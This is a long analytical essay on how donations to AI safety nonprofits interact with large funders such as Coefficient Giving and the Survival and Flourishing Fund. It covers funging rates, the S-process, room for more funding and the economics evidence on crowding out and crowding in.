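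Not every gap carries over, because a researcher takes another job or the moment for a study passes. Let *d* be the share of the unfilled gap that disappears each year before the funder returns. Each year the gift saves a fraction *d* of what remains of it, and the funder's response halves the rest. Adding up the years gives

total saved per dollar = *d* + *d* × (1 − *d*)/2 + *d* × ((1 − *d*)/2)² + … = 2*d* / (1 + *d*)

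and the long-run funging rate is one minus this, or (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*). If 10% of the gap disappears each year, *f* is 0.82. If half does, it is 0.33. A donation toward a one-time opportunity therefore suffers much less displacement than one toward a general budget shortfall that will still be there next year.

Gifts to young organizations can have the opposite effect. A new research group that gets enough money to hire in its first year will probably need a bigger budget in its second, so the early gift can widen the later funding gap and draw in more of the large funder's money.

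GiveWell abandoned the 2015 policy within a year. Since 2016, Good Ventures has given to GiveWell's top charities out of a budget that doesn't depend on the size of their funding gaps. It can still move money between charities within that budget, so *f* for any particular charity could be high.

### Open Philanthropy's reluctance to pay more than half

Open Philanthropy had a second reason to leave part of a budget to others. It didn't want organizations to depend on it so heavily that their funding became "fragile". It usually tried to provide no more than half of an organization's money.

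*A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how this worked for one AI safety group. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, half of MIRI's conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend. The grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half. Open Philanthropy was also open to giving more later if MIRI could use the money well and raised enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

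A cap of this kind can make an outside dollar unusually valuable. Suppose a nonprofit could use $2 million, and a funder would be willing to pay all of it but won't provide more than half of the nonprofit's actual income. If other donors give $600,000, the funder can give at most $600,000. When another donor adds $100,000, the funder can add $100,000 too, so the nonprofit gains $200,000 and the funging rate is −1. In general, with a cap of *c*, each outside dollar lets the funder give another *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars, which is $2 if the cap is two-thirds.

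The effect ends once outside donors have given $1 million, because the nonprofit then has its $2 million. If they give $100,000 more, the funder may well cut its grant by the same amount, which would move the rate from −1 to 1. The effect also depends on whether the funder calculates its share from actual income or from a planned budget. Open Philanthropy set MIRI's grant at half of a planned budget, so once MIRI had met the condition, an extra outside dollar didn't change the grant. That dollar could help bring in more from Open Philanthropy only if Open Philanthropy also agreed that MIRI should grow.

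The released money has an opportunity cost, as matched money does. With *f* = −1, an outside dollar is worth 2*v* − *s* × *b*, which is 2.0 in the earlier example and 1.0 if the nonprofit is exactly at the funder's bar. But a nonprofit held back by a cap is more likely than most to be well above the bar.

The cap has weakened since 2017, if it was ever strict. Open Philanthropy's leaders later described it as nervousness about being a dominant funder, and said they provided more than half of the budget at many effective altruism organizations. Sometimes they estimated the total money available from all of an organization's potential funders and paid their share, which was often about two-thirds. They thought outside gifts had some multiplying effect, but less than one-for-one.

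Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants suggest that it no longer limits itself to half of a grantee's funding. It approved $160 million for Resolution, which would have to raise as much from other sources to stay within the old limit. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. Around the time of that announcement, GiveWell reported that it had raised $415 million from all its donors in the previous year.

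This is indirect evidence, and Coefficient may still hold back in particular cases. In an appeal to other funders, Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend AI safety grants to them that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If that is right, some very good grants still need money from other funders, for whatever reason. But before assuming a negative funging rate, a donor should ask the nonprofit whether Coefficient named a maximum share and whether the current grant has reached it.

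### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, divides costs with an algorithm called the S-process, short for "simulation process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each evaluator, or "recommender", draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good they think the next dollar would do after any given amount. The algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving a little of the money assigned to that evaluator to the applicant whose next dollar the evaluator values most. Every grant moves that applicant along everyone's curve, so nobody pays for something that another participant has already covered. Funders can run the simulation with different amounts assigned to each evaluator before they decide whose judgment to follow.

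Suppose two funders, Priya and Sam, each have $300,000 and do their own evaluations. The applicants are a research lab, a policy group and a training program. The numbers are their estimates of how much good each dollar would do within an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Priya | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 5, 1 |
| Policy group | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Training program | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 6, 3 |

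Priya and Sam take turns giving a dollar at a time. Priya starts with the lab and Sam with the training program. After each has given $100,000, Priya values the next dollar to the lab at 6 and the first dollar to the policy group at 7, so she moves to the policy group. Sam stays with the training program because he values the next dollar there at 6 and the next dollar to the lab at 5.

Once Priya and Sam have each given $200,000, both prefer the lab, so each gives it $50,000 to make up its second $100,000. Priya then gives her last $50,000 to the policy group, and Sam gives his to the training program. The lab ends up with $200,000, the policy group with $150,000 and the training program with $250,000.

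Small turns matter because, with turns of $100,000, the result would depend on who went first. If Priya went first, she would pay for all of the lab and the training program would get $300,000. If Sam went first, he would pay for half of the lab and each of the three applicants would get $200,000.

Priya and Sam can offset an outside donation here too. Suppose a third person gives the lab $10,000 before the round, and Priya and Sam know about it. The lab still finishes with $200,000, and the policy group and the training program each get $5,000 more. The funging rate is 1, though Priya and Sam grant the freed money in the same round. If they don't know about the gift, or it arrives after the round, the lab keeps all of it, at least until it applies again.

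The giver's dilemma also remains in a milder form. If Sam pretends he sees no value in the lab, Priya pays for all of its second $100,000 herself. The training program then gets $300,000 and the policy group $100,000. By Sam's real values, he has moved $50,000 from something worth 1 per dollar to something worth 3.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator for the fund four times, thinks this is manageable. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says that people can game the process to some extent, but not without making it obvious, and that the fund shuts out those who try. This is more convincing for crude manipulation than for Sam's kind, because an evaluator who rates a lab a little lower than he thinks it deserves looks the same as one who is honestly lukewarm.

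Mowshowitz is more worried about the workload. The fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a preliminary filter, and it expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours, which is at most nine minutes per application. He has often spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He writes that nobody can keep so many applications in mind at once and that the process was "clearly breaking down". He complains that a single marginal value has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and sees no easy way around it. If evaluators rush their curves, the algorithm will divide the money according to poor estimates.

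### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, offers a version of the S-process to a wider group of funders. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he invites anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to join, though this isn't a strict minimum. He mainly asks that a new funder have a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. Funders can choose grants themselves or assign money to evaluators such as Mowshowitz. Evaluators don't have to consider every application, which should relieve some of the strain. They earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%, so $100,000 in grants costs $105,000.

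Habryka describes a rule under which funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest. Applied literally, the rule would have Priya and Sam each pay $100,000 toward the lab, regardless of who gives first.

Under this rule, a small funder pays only a small share of a joint project. Suppose one funder has $100,000, another has $10 million, and both want a project to receive $101,000. The small funder pays $1,000 and the large one pays $100,000, which leaves the small funder $99,000 for other projects. If the two have identical priorities, the small funder's $100,000 funds slightly more of the lowest-priority projects on their shared list. If the small funder likes a good project that nobody else would support, all the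 money it gives to that project is additional. Joining is therefore most useful to donors who correctly disagree with the large funders about something.

The platform also makes it harder for funders to wait for others to pay. Participants can see one another's priorities and simulate the results. If one funder changes a budget, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. Funders who then don't send the money within two months can't take part again.

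Based on tentative pledges, Habryka expected to distribute around $20 million in the first round, with recommendations due by about October 23, 2026. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders provided $10 million, which resembles the half-of-budget cap applied to a whole round. The other pledges on Habryka's list add up to about $14.3 million, including roughly $5 million from Moskovitz and $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. If those pledges held, they already exceeded Tallinn's condition by about $4.3 million, and a new funder's $100,000 would not have released any more of his money.

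## How much more money an organization can use well

The value of a gift also depends on *v*, the good an organization does with its next dollar, which usually falls as its budget grows. An organization's room for more funding is the extra money it could use before *v* drops below a chosen level.

### GiveWell's method

GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) estimates how much more money charities that deliver malaria medicine, vitamins and cash could use well. GiveWell started with the amount each charity said it could use productively over three years. It then subtracted the money the charity already had, the income GiveWell expected from the charity's regular donors, and the grants GiveWell was recommending to Open Philanthropy. It did not subtract gifts that its own advice to the public would bring in, because it would then have advised readers not to give on the assumption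 that they would.

It then split each charity's funding needs into parts and estimated the value of each part as a multiple of the good the same money would do if given as cash to very poor households.

| Funding gap | Size | Value (multiple of cash) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine in four countries, 2022 | $36 million | 17 | High |
| Vitamin A in more Kenyan counties | $1.5 million | 13 | High |
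| Deworming in India, 2022 | $1.7 million | 100 | Low |
| GiveDirectly's cash transfers | Over $450 million | 1 | Low |

The Indian deworming program had by far the highest value per dollar, but the charity running it already held enough money to fund it for three years. GiveWell thought that more money would not affect the charity's plans in the next year. GiveDirectly could have used hundreds of millions of dollars, but at a fraction of the value per dollar.

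The phrase "funding gap" can misleadingly suggest that money is useful until the gap closes and useless afterward. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* mentions the criticism that a curve of impact against funding is generally clearer. GiveWell's ranked pieces approximate such a curve in steps, and the evaluators in the S-process draw the full curve.

Room for more funding also depends on how cost-effective a funder requires opportunities to be. GiveWell has defined its room for more funding as the sum of the opportunities it has found at or above a given level of cost-effectiveness, so lowering that bar creates more room even if no charity changes its plans. According to GiveWell (2026), it sets the bar where it expects to fund everything above it, and lowers the bar when it expects more money.

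A donor can treat an AI safety nonprofit in much the same way:

1. Ask for its budget at two or three sizes over the same period, and what each larger size adds.
2. Subtract the money it has and the grants that funders have promised.
3. Subtract what other donors will probably give anyway.
4. Add the reserve it needs, in months of spending.
5. Split the remainder into pieces, such as a hire, a project or three more months of salaries, and compare their value per dollar with the funder's bar.

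The third step is the hardest. In one allocation to the same deworming charity, GiveWell rated both technical assistance and monitoring in India as more than 20 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It paid for all the technical assistance it wanted to support but only part of the monitoring, because it was wary of paying for something that other funders would otherwise have covered.

Sometimes an organization estimates how much more money it can use well. In Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026), Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit that he helps with advice and fundraising, asks for $650,000. Its staff say this would let them grow about as fast as is realistic over the next 12 months. Each dollar beyond that amount is presumably worth a good deal less.

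### Forethought's two budgets

Forethought, a British nonprofit, studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million, for about 13 full-time-equivalent staff, and an expansion budget of $5.1 million, for about 16. Forethought already had enough money to cover the baseline until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to extend the baseline to June 2027, or $3.9 million to fund the expansion budget until then.

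| Money | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Already in hand | Baseline staff until mid-December 2026 |
| First $2.4 million | The same staff until June 2027 |
| Next $1.5 million | About three more staff, plus fellowships and events, until June 2027 |

The second tier, $1.5 million, was probably worth more per dollar than the first, $2.4 million. Forethought would not need the first tier to pay salaries for another year, so it had that year to raise the money. The second tier would let it hire from a strong pool of applicants it was already evaluating, who might take other jobs if they had to wait. A donation toward a one-time opportunity like this also displaces less money from other funders.

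However, a donor can't assume that the money will go to the better use. If Forethought had raised only $1 million, it could have run the expansion budget in 2026 and run out of money that December, or kept to the baseline budget and lasted about two and a half months longer. A cautious director would choose the baseline, and the donation would go unspent for a year.

Coefficient and Longview had both endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to donors. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's head explains that Coefficient had checked with Good Ventures, which did not consider the organization a good fit for its current preferences. Good Ventures therefore had no grant to cut if others gave more. Forethought relied on private donors who shared its outlook, and they could not easily fill its funding gap. They could still give less if they saw the gap closing, so the funging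 rate was probably low but not zero.

It is harder to say how steeply the value falls. Forethought's head calls the organization a high-variance bet whose impact is difficult to estimate numerically. An employee of FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, attempted a similar estimate in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*. For 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July 2026, the tool estimated the chance of a particular result by the end of 2028 at three levels of funding.

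The tool estimated the chance that two official policy documents would cite Forethought's new research as a basis for action. The chance was 12% with no donation, 15% with $500,000 and 21% with the full $2.9 million that Forethought was then seeking. By these estimates, the first $500,000 would add 6 percentage points per million dollars, and the rest would add 2.5.

In 17 of the 18 proposals, the first part of the money bought more per dollar than the rest, typically a little over twice as much. The two were equal for AI Safety Camp, a small program. But an AI model asked about three sizes of donation would probably predict diminishing returns for almost any organization, so this is weak evidence about these ones. Citations are also a narrow measure of research. Still, the last dollar of a request may do half as much as the first.

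### Reserves and income from others

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million (MIRI, 2025). The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a smaller research group, aimed for only 12 months. By that standard, MIRI already had $2 million more than it needed. If it had wanted three years of funding, the longest that GiveWell generally allowed, it would have been $14 million short.

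MIRI already had the money for its planned work in 2026, so the first $6 million would not have paid for that work. It could still have changed what MIRI did. MIRI was unsure, partly because of funding, whether to hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more, and an organization with two years of money can make firmer promises to new staff. A donor could have asked MIRI which hires it would make that spring with another $1 million. If it would have made none, the money would only have postponed the next fundraiser.

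Forecasts of an organization's other income can be badly wrong, as MIRI's next few months showed. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave MIRI $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and soon afterward Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 looking for money, but raised over $16 million in a few months.

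The $2.9 million was roughly what MIRI still lacked at the time, by its own count. If the anonymous donor meant to fill whatever gap remained, each extra dollar from the public in December would have reduced that gift by a dollar. Moskovitz's gift was larger than the whole target, so it can't have been the same kind of top-up, but it did change the value of other people's donations. After all the new donations, MIRI had enough money for about three years at its median budget. An extra $1,000 would have helped close a shortfall in December, but by spring it would have added to a large reserve.

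GiveWell has misjudged its own income too. It received more than it chose to spend in 2021 and expected to do so again in 2022, but then reported that it no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it was finding (GiveWell, 2022).

### What happened when the field's funding grew

In the judgment of Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same as the organization's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. (Coefficient's later figures are slightly higher.) The team tripled its staff in about a year, so its grants grew almost in proportion to its staff. If AI safety as a whole were running out of good uses for money, the grants should have become worse as spending rose.

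This is the funder's own assessment, and most of the 2025 grants were too recent to have produced results. Coefficient had also published a call for proposals, so the team had more projects to choose from as well as more people to review them. But if Hazell's claim is even roughly right, money was probably not the limit in 2024. If the team had already funded every good project, it would have had to accept clearly worse ones to triple its spending.

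The claim is less informative about 2026, when Coefficient is committing over $1 billion across a wider portfolio. Constant returns between $40 million and $140 million don't imply constant returns up to $1 billion.

### Projects that nobody has time to review

In November 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025) counts six AI grantmakers at Longview going into 2026. If Coefficient's three investigators handled all of its 200 or more technical grants that year, each approved more than one a week and also reviewed the proposals they rejected. A former Coefficient grantmaker recalls that plausible proposals regularly waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them.

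Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on the most important ones. It can move quickly, though. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute. Unknown researchers with an equally good idea would probably wait longer.

These accounts come from grantmakers, who know the work but tend to notice their own shortage of staff time first. But Forethought was still short of money after two of the field's largest funders had reviewed and endorsed it. Staff time is probably the main limit for projects that Coefficient's usual donors are willing to support, while money is probably the main limit for other projects.

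For a good project that nobody has reviewed, the funging rate is zero for now. The next dollar it receives may also do much more good than a dollar at the bar, because nobody has yet given it enough for returns to fall.

Suppose two researchers have enough money for four months, and a large funder needs six months to decide on their application. A donor who gives them $40,000 to cover the other two months may keep the pair together. If the funder then approves the application, the donation has saved a project that the funder will pay for. If the researchers could have lived on savings for those two months, the donation adds much less, and the funder may subtract any unspent money from its grant.

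A donor can't tell from outside whether several funders have rejected a project or no one has reviewed it, so the donor should ask the researchers where they applied and what they heard back.

### Giving now or later

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) uses the same falling returns to argue for giving before Anthropic's employees can donate. He imagines that others will give his favorite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he has $200,000, he can give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's money this year but only 1% next year. He regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

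He thinks early money is especially valuable when it helps an organization prepare for more. KSL reports that GiveDirectly, for example, has secured investments in a mobile phone supply chain in case donations grow, because recipients need phones to receive its transfers.

Some opportunities also expire. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028, because politicians are still forming their positions on AI. The post's main example was the November midterm elections, which are now over.

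Kaufman warned that Anthropic could fail, the listing could take years, or the employees could prefer other causes. The listing has happened, but the money is still uncertain. The news site TechCrunch estimated that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading. Canelakes uses the same method to calculate that they were worth about $144 billion two trading days later.

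The risk that new money never arrives weakens Kaufman's argument less than it might seem. In a simple model, adding 1% to a charity's yearly income always does the same amount of good, so the value of a small gift is inversely proportional to what others give. If others give $1 million this year, a dollar saved until next year has the following value compared with a dollar given now.

| Others give $10 million next year | Others give $1 million again | Others give only $200,000 | Value of a saved dollar |
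|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.68 |

Even if it is certain that no new money will come, waiting is only as good as giving now. Saving becomes better when there is a real chance that the existing money will shrink, because a dollar is worth five times as much to a charity that has lost 80% of its donations. In the fourth row, a 10% chance of such a loss is enough to cancel the advantage of giving early.

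The 10% and 80% figures come from Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on his draft reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hit the old donors along with the new ones.

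People left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organizations with FTX money. After FTX collapsed, more organizations were competing for about as much funding as there had been before it began donating.

The model probably exaggerates the danger, since large funders have other assets and some of their grants run for several years. A charity can also save the money itself, as MIRI does, but the donor then can't pick a different charity after a crash. A donor who saves personally should at least not keep the money in AI shares. Another of Chen's commenters points out that a dollar donated after a crash may do much less good, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly and the work would be less urgent.

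## Whether large grants attract or discourage other donors

A large grant to a nonprofit may lead other donors to give it more, which economists call crowding in, or less, which they call crowding out. Most of their evidence comes from government grants to ordinary charities in the United States, Canada and Britain. The direction matters to a small donor because a gift that displaces part of a large grant also removes any effect that part would have had on other people's giving.

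### Three effects of a large grant

Suppose a nonprofit raises $300,000 a year from individuals and then receives $1 million from a foundation. Some of its donors read the announcement, decide that their money will do more elsewhere, and stop giving. Others never hear about the grant but give less because the director, no longer worried about salaries, cancels the year-end appeal. People who had been unsure whether the nonprofit was any good assume that the foundation looked into it carefully, and they give for the first time.

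When a study finds no change in total donations, large effects may be cancelling out. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, describes an earlier example in which government grants lowered the average gift but raised the number of donors, leaving the total about the same.

### When charities stop asking

Early models of crowding out did not include fundraising, so any fall in donations had to come from donors' own decisions. Andreoni and Payne (2003), in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising*, studied the charities' behavior using the tax returns of 233 arts organizations and 534 social service organizations from 1982 to 1998. For each extra $1,000 in government grants, the arts organizations cut their fundraising spending by $265 on average and the social service organizations by $54.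 These cuts amounted to more than half of the arts organizations' fundraising and about a third of the social service organizations'.

The effect of grants on donations is hard to measure because both often rise for the same reason. After a hurricane, both the government and the public give more to relief charities, so grants appear to attract donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) needed something that changes a charity's grants without otherwise affecting its donors. They used the seniority of the state's members of the House of Representatives, which can affect how much federal money reaches the state.

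The study covered 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, between 1985 and 2002. In a simple comparison, an extra $1,000 in grants was associated with about $25 more in donations. In an estimate using only the changes in grants that seniority predicted, the same $1,000 reduced donations by $757.

They then estimated how much of the $757 fall in donations came from the charities' own behavior. A $1,000 grant led a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising would have brought in about $5.64, so the charity lost roughly $800 in donations, slightly more than the whole fall. The donors' own reaction to the grant was therefore a small increase in giving, about $40. Counting the grant and the fundraising savings, the charity still ended up roughly $400 better off.

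The $757 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $180 to $1,340. Leaving out crime and legal charities lowers it to $548, while adding environmental charities raises it to $1,262. The choice of seniority is also a little awkward, because charities in states with more senior Democratic representatives received smaller grants, and the explanations that Andreoni and Payne suggest for this are speculative. The share of crowding out due to fundraising is much more stable, at 72% or more in every version they tried.

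*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In* (Andreoni, 2019) summarizes a Canadian study in which Andreoni and Payne followed more than 13,000 charities for over 15 years. They found that donations fell by close to the full amount of the government grants. The entire fall came from money raised at events such as gala dinners, while people who gave directly gave more after a grant.

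Gayle's newer study adds competition between charities. He estimates a model in which several nonprofits in one area seek the same donors and each takes the others into account when choosing its fundraising. When he removes the competition, reduced fundraising is by far the main cause of crowding out. With competition, charities cut their fundraising less, and the donors' own reactions often matter slightly more. He also finds that donors' reactions to grants vary with their income and race, which may help explain why studies of different charities disagree.

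### Laboratory and field results

De Wit and Bekkers (2016), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined the results of many earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out (private donations fell as government support rose), and one-third showed crowding in (they rose together). In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by 64 cents on average, while in studies of real donations it was associated with an increase of 6 cents.

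The 64 cents is close to the result of Andreoni's 1993 experiment, in which players offset 71.5% of a tax. Participants in such experiments usually know how much the government has contributed, and there are no fundraisers to cut back and no doubts about the charity's competence. The experiments therefore measure mainly how well-informed donors react when their money is less needed. Real donors often don't know what grants a charity receives, and those who do may take a grant as a sign of quality.

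Some of the gap probably comes from error in the field studies. In Andreoni and Payne's data, a simple comparison also showed a small increase, but this became a large decrease once they accounted for common causes. Economists still disagree about how often crowding out happens. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations* finds little evidence for it. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reviews four families of theory and concludes that none adequately explains the mixed results.

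### Seed money and signals of quality

A grant can also make other people's gifts more useful. If a project needs a minimum sum to go ahead, each donor has to worry that the others won't give enough, and a large early gift reduces that worry. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this during a fundraising campaign at the University of Central Florida.

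They wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before, asking for help to buy computers for a new environmental policy center. They assigned 500 households to each of six computers, which cost $3,000 apiece. The letters differed only in the share of the cost that the center had already raised and whether it would return the donations if the appeal fell short. The table combines the groups with and without the refund offer.

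| Already raised, per computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| $1,000 (33%) | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| $2,000 (67%) | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the seed money for the two computers rises by $3,400 and donations rise by $2,679, or about 79 cents for each extra dollar of seed money. The refund offer increased donations by only about 20%. If people had held back mainly for fear of wasting their gift, the refund should have helped more, so the seed money may also have suggested that someone else believed in the center. The letter didn't say who gave the seed money, so the households were not responding to a famous name.

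Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, used a large set of American tax returns to test whether grants signal a charity's quality to donors. He reasoned that a grant should reveal more about a young charity than an established one, because donors know less about young charities. In his data, government grants attracted private donations, and the effect was larger for younger charities.

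Heutel also tested whether private donations affect government grants and found no evidence that they do. In the displacement formula, that is a funging rate of about zero for government agencies. This is weak evidence about Coefficient, whose staff are more likely to discuss a nonprofit's other income before setting the size of a grant.

The most convincing comparison comes from the British National Lottery, which funds charities out of its revenues. Andreoni describes a study he did with Payne and Sarah Smith of over 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for grants of more than £60,000. A panel of citizens scored each application, then met to choose the winners, and sometimes chose a charity over another with a similar or slightly better score. Comparing such charities before and after the decision is therefore close to a randomized experiment.

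The winners' total income rose, and the increase lasted well beyond the year of the award. Because total income includes the grant, the rise shows only that other donors did not fully offset it by giving less, but Andreoni thinks the data point to crowding in. The evidence for crowding in was strongest among charities with incomes below £1 million.

Rich donors seem to respond to signals too, but slowly. Levin, Levitt and List, in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, ran an experiment on more than 5,000 wealthy potential donors to a university. Evidence of a program's quality influenced how much they gave but not whether they gave, and the effect often appeared only after a long delay. A study that measured donations for only a few months after a grant could miss most of such an effect.

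Researchers have studied private foundations much less than governments. *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving* matches Canadian social welfare and community charities with the foundations that fund them, and estimates that an extra dollar from a foundation attracts three dollars of private donations, much more than the other studies suggest. Foundations look for promising charities, which attract donations anyway, so some of the three dollars would probably have come without the grant.

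### How other donors change the value of a displaced gift

Let *g* be the change in other donors' gifts to a nonprofit when a large funder gives it one more dollar. If someone donates a dollar and the funder cuts its grant by *f*, other donors' gifts change by −*f* × *g*. The nonprofit's income changes by

1 − *f* × (1 + *g*)

The table applies this to some of the estimates, with a funging rate of 0.8.

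| Basis for the estimate | *g* | Change in the nonprofit's income per donated dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Payne, 2011 | −0.76 | +$0.81 |
| Experiments, in de Wit and Bekkers | −0.64 | +$0.71 |
| Other donors don't react | 0 | +$0.20 |
| Field studies, in de Wit and Bekkers | +0.06 | +$0.15 |
| List and Lucking-Reiley | +0.79 | −$0.43 |
| *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving* | +3.00 | −$2.20 |

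In the last two rows, a donation leaves the nonprofit with less money, because the funder's smaller grant attracts so much less from everyone else. This is very unlikely for a small donation. A grant of $950,000 is about as strong an endorsement as one of $1 million, so cutting a grant by a few thousand dollars should not change what other donors think of the nonprofit. The cut does leave a slightly larger funding gap, which other donors may notice and the nonprofit may work harder to fill. For a small donation, *g* is therefore probably negative or close to zero, even if the grant as a whole attracted a lot of money.

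The upper rows can exaggerate the benefit, because other donors may be adding money they would otherwise have given to another good nonprofit. In the earlier example, the nonprofit's next dollar is worth 1.5 and the funder spends 55% of its freed money in time, so a donated dollar is worth 0.74 if nobody else reacts. With *g* at −0.64, other donors add 51 cents. If they would otherwise have spent that money on themselves, the donated dollar is worth 1.51. If they would have given it to an equally good nonprofit, the donated dollar is still worth 0.74.

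### What carries over to AI safety

Donors to AI safety are more like participants in laboratory experiments than like the general public. Many of them know one another, Coefficient publishes its grants, and the funders in Lightcone Commons can see one another's priorities. I expect them to notice when a nonprofit needs their money less and to react strongly. For example, after Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, a donor who followed the field had a good reason to give elsewhere.

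Players in the laboratory paid for the extra contribution through a tax, while small donors don't pay for Coefficient's grants. This difference matters less than it seems because, in the theory behind the neutrality theorem, a donor with many other good uses for money cuts back by nearly a dollar for each dollar that a stranger gives.

Fundraising works differently in AI safety, where a small research group is more likely to spend its director's time on applications and conversations than to hold gala dinners. The donors whom MIRI no longer has to approach after receiving large gifts probably care about AI safety in general, so much of their money will go to other groups in the field. The same amount of crowding out at one nonprofit is therefore likely to reduce funding for AI safety less than it would for, say, local theater. The tax-return studies don't show where the donations lost to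 crowding out went, though, and some of that money may have left charity altogether.

How much a donor learns from a large grant depends on how much they already know. Someone who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund has opinions about most of the nonprofits and may learn little from another grant. An Anthropic employee with newly sellable stock may have a lot to give and little time to investigate. Such donors are in roughly the same position as ordinary donors to the young charities Heutel studied, and a large grant could influence them a great deal. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

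People can also misinterpret a grant that covers only part of an organization's budget. One Coefficient Giving program funds organizations that raise money for effective charities or help people into high-impact careers, and it often caps its share of their budgets so that they find other donors. In the comments on Coefficient's 2026 plans for the program, one person reported meeting people who assumed that an organization without full funding from Coefficient must have little use for more money. A Coefficient employee replied that a partial grant doesn't mean this, because the program funds an organization only if it meets the program's bar at its full projected budget.

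Another commenter pointed out that an organization can clear the bar at its full budget even if the last part of that budget adds very little. If the first 80% of the spending has a value of 10 per dollar and the rest has none, the average is 8, but a donor who fills the gap pays for the last 20%. Coefficient doesn't publish its assessments of individual grantees, but it says it is happy to discuss them with interested donors, who could ask how much the last part of the budget adds.

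### Coefficient's outside donors

Coefficient Giving directed about $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the 2024 total. Its Partnerships team, which works with these donors, has grown from 2 people to 10, and Berger writes that the organization's new name has already helped it work with more of them.

This growth doesn't show that Coefficient's grants attract other people's money. The $200 million is money that Coefficient helped to direct, across all of its causes. Crowding in would mean that donors gave more to a nonprofit because Coefficient had funded it. Some of these donors might have given the same amount to similar work without Coefficient's help. The AI boom was also making potential donors richer and more interested in AI, while Coefficient had five times as many people looking for them. More staff and richer donors could account for the increase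 even if Coefficient's grants influenced nobody.

The effect of endorsements is also hard to measure. Forethought mentions its endorsements from Longview and Coefficient when it asks for donations, which suggests its staff expect them to help. But the qualities that persuaded Longview and Coefficient would also persuade other donors, and an endorsement often comes with introductions to people who are ready to give. Even if a nonprofit's donations double after an endorsement, some of the increase may come from its own work, and some may be money that the same advisers would otherwise have sent to another nonprofit.

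Funders could learn more by repeating the lottery study's method. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has evaluators' curves for each applicant that reaches its main round, and Coefficient has records of proposals that it narrowly accepted or rejected. Either could compare how much nonprofits just above and just below its funding cutoff raised from other donors over the next two years. But the lottery study had over 5,000 applications, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had a little over 200, so only a very large effect would show up in a single round.

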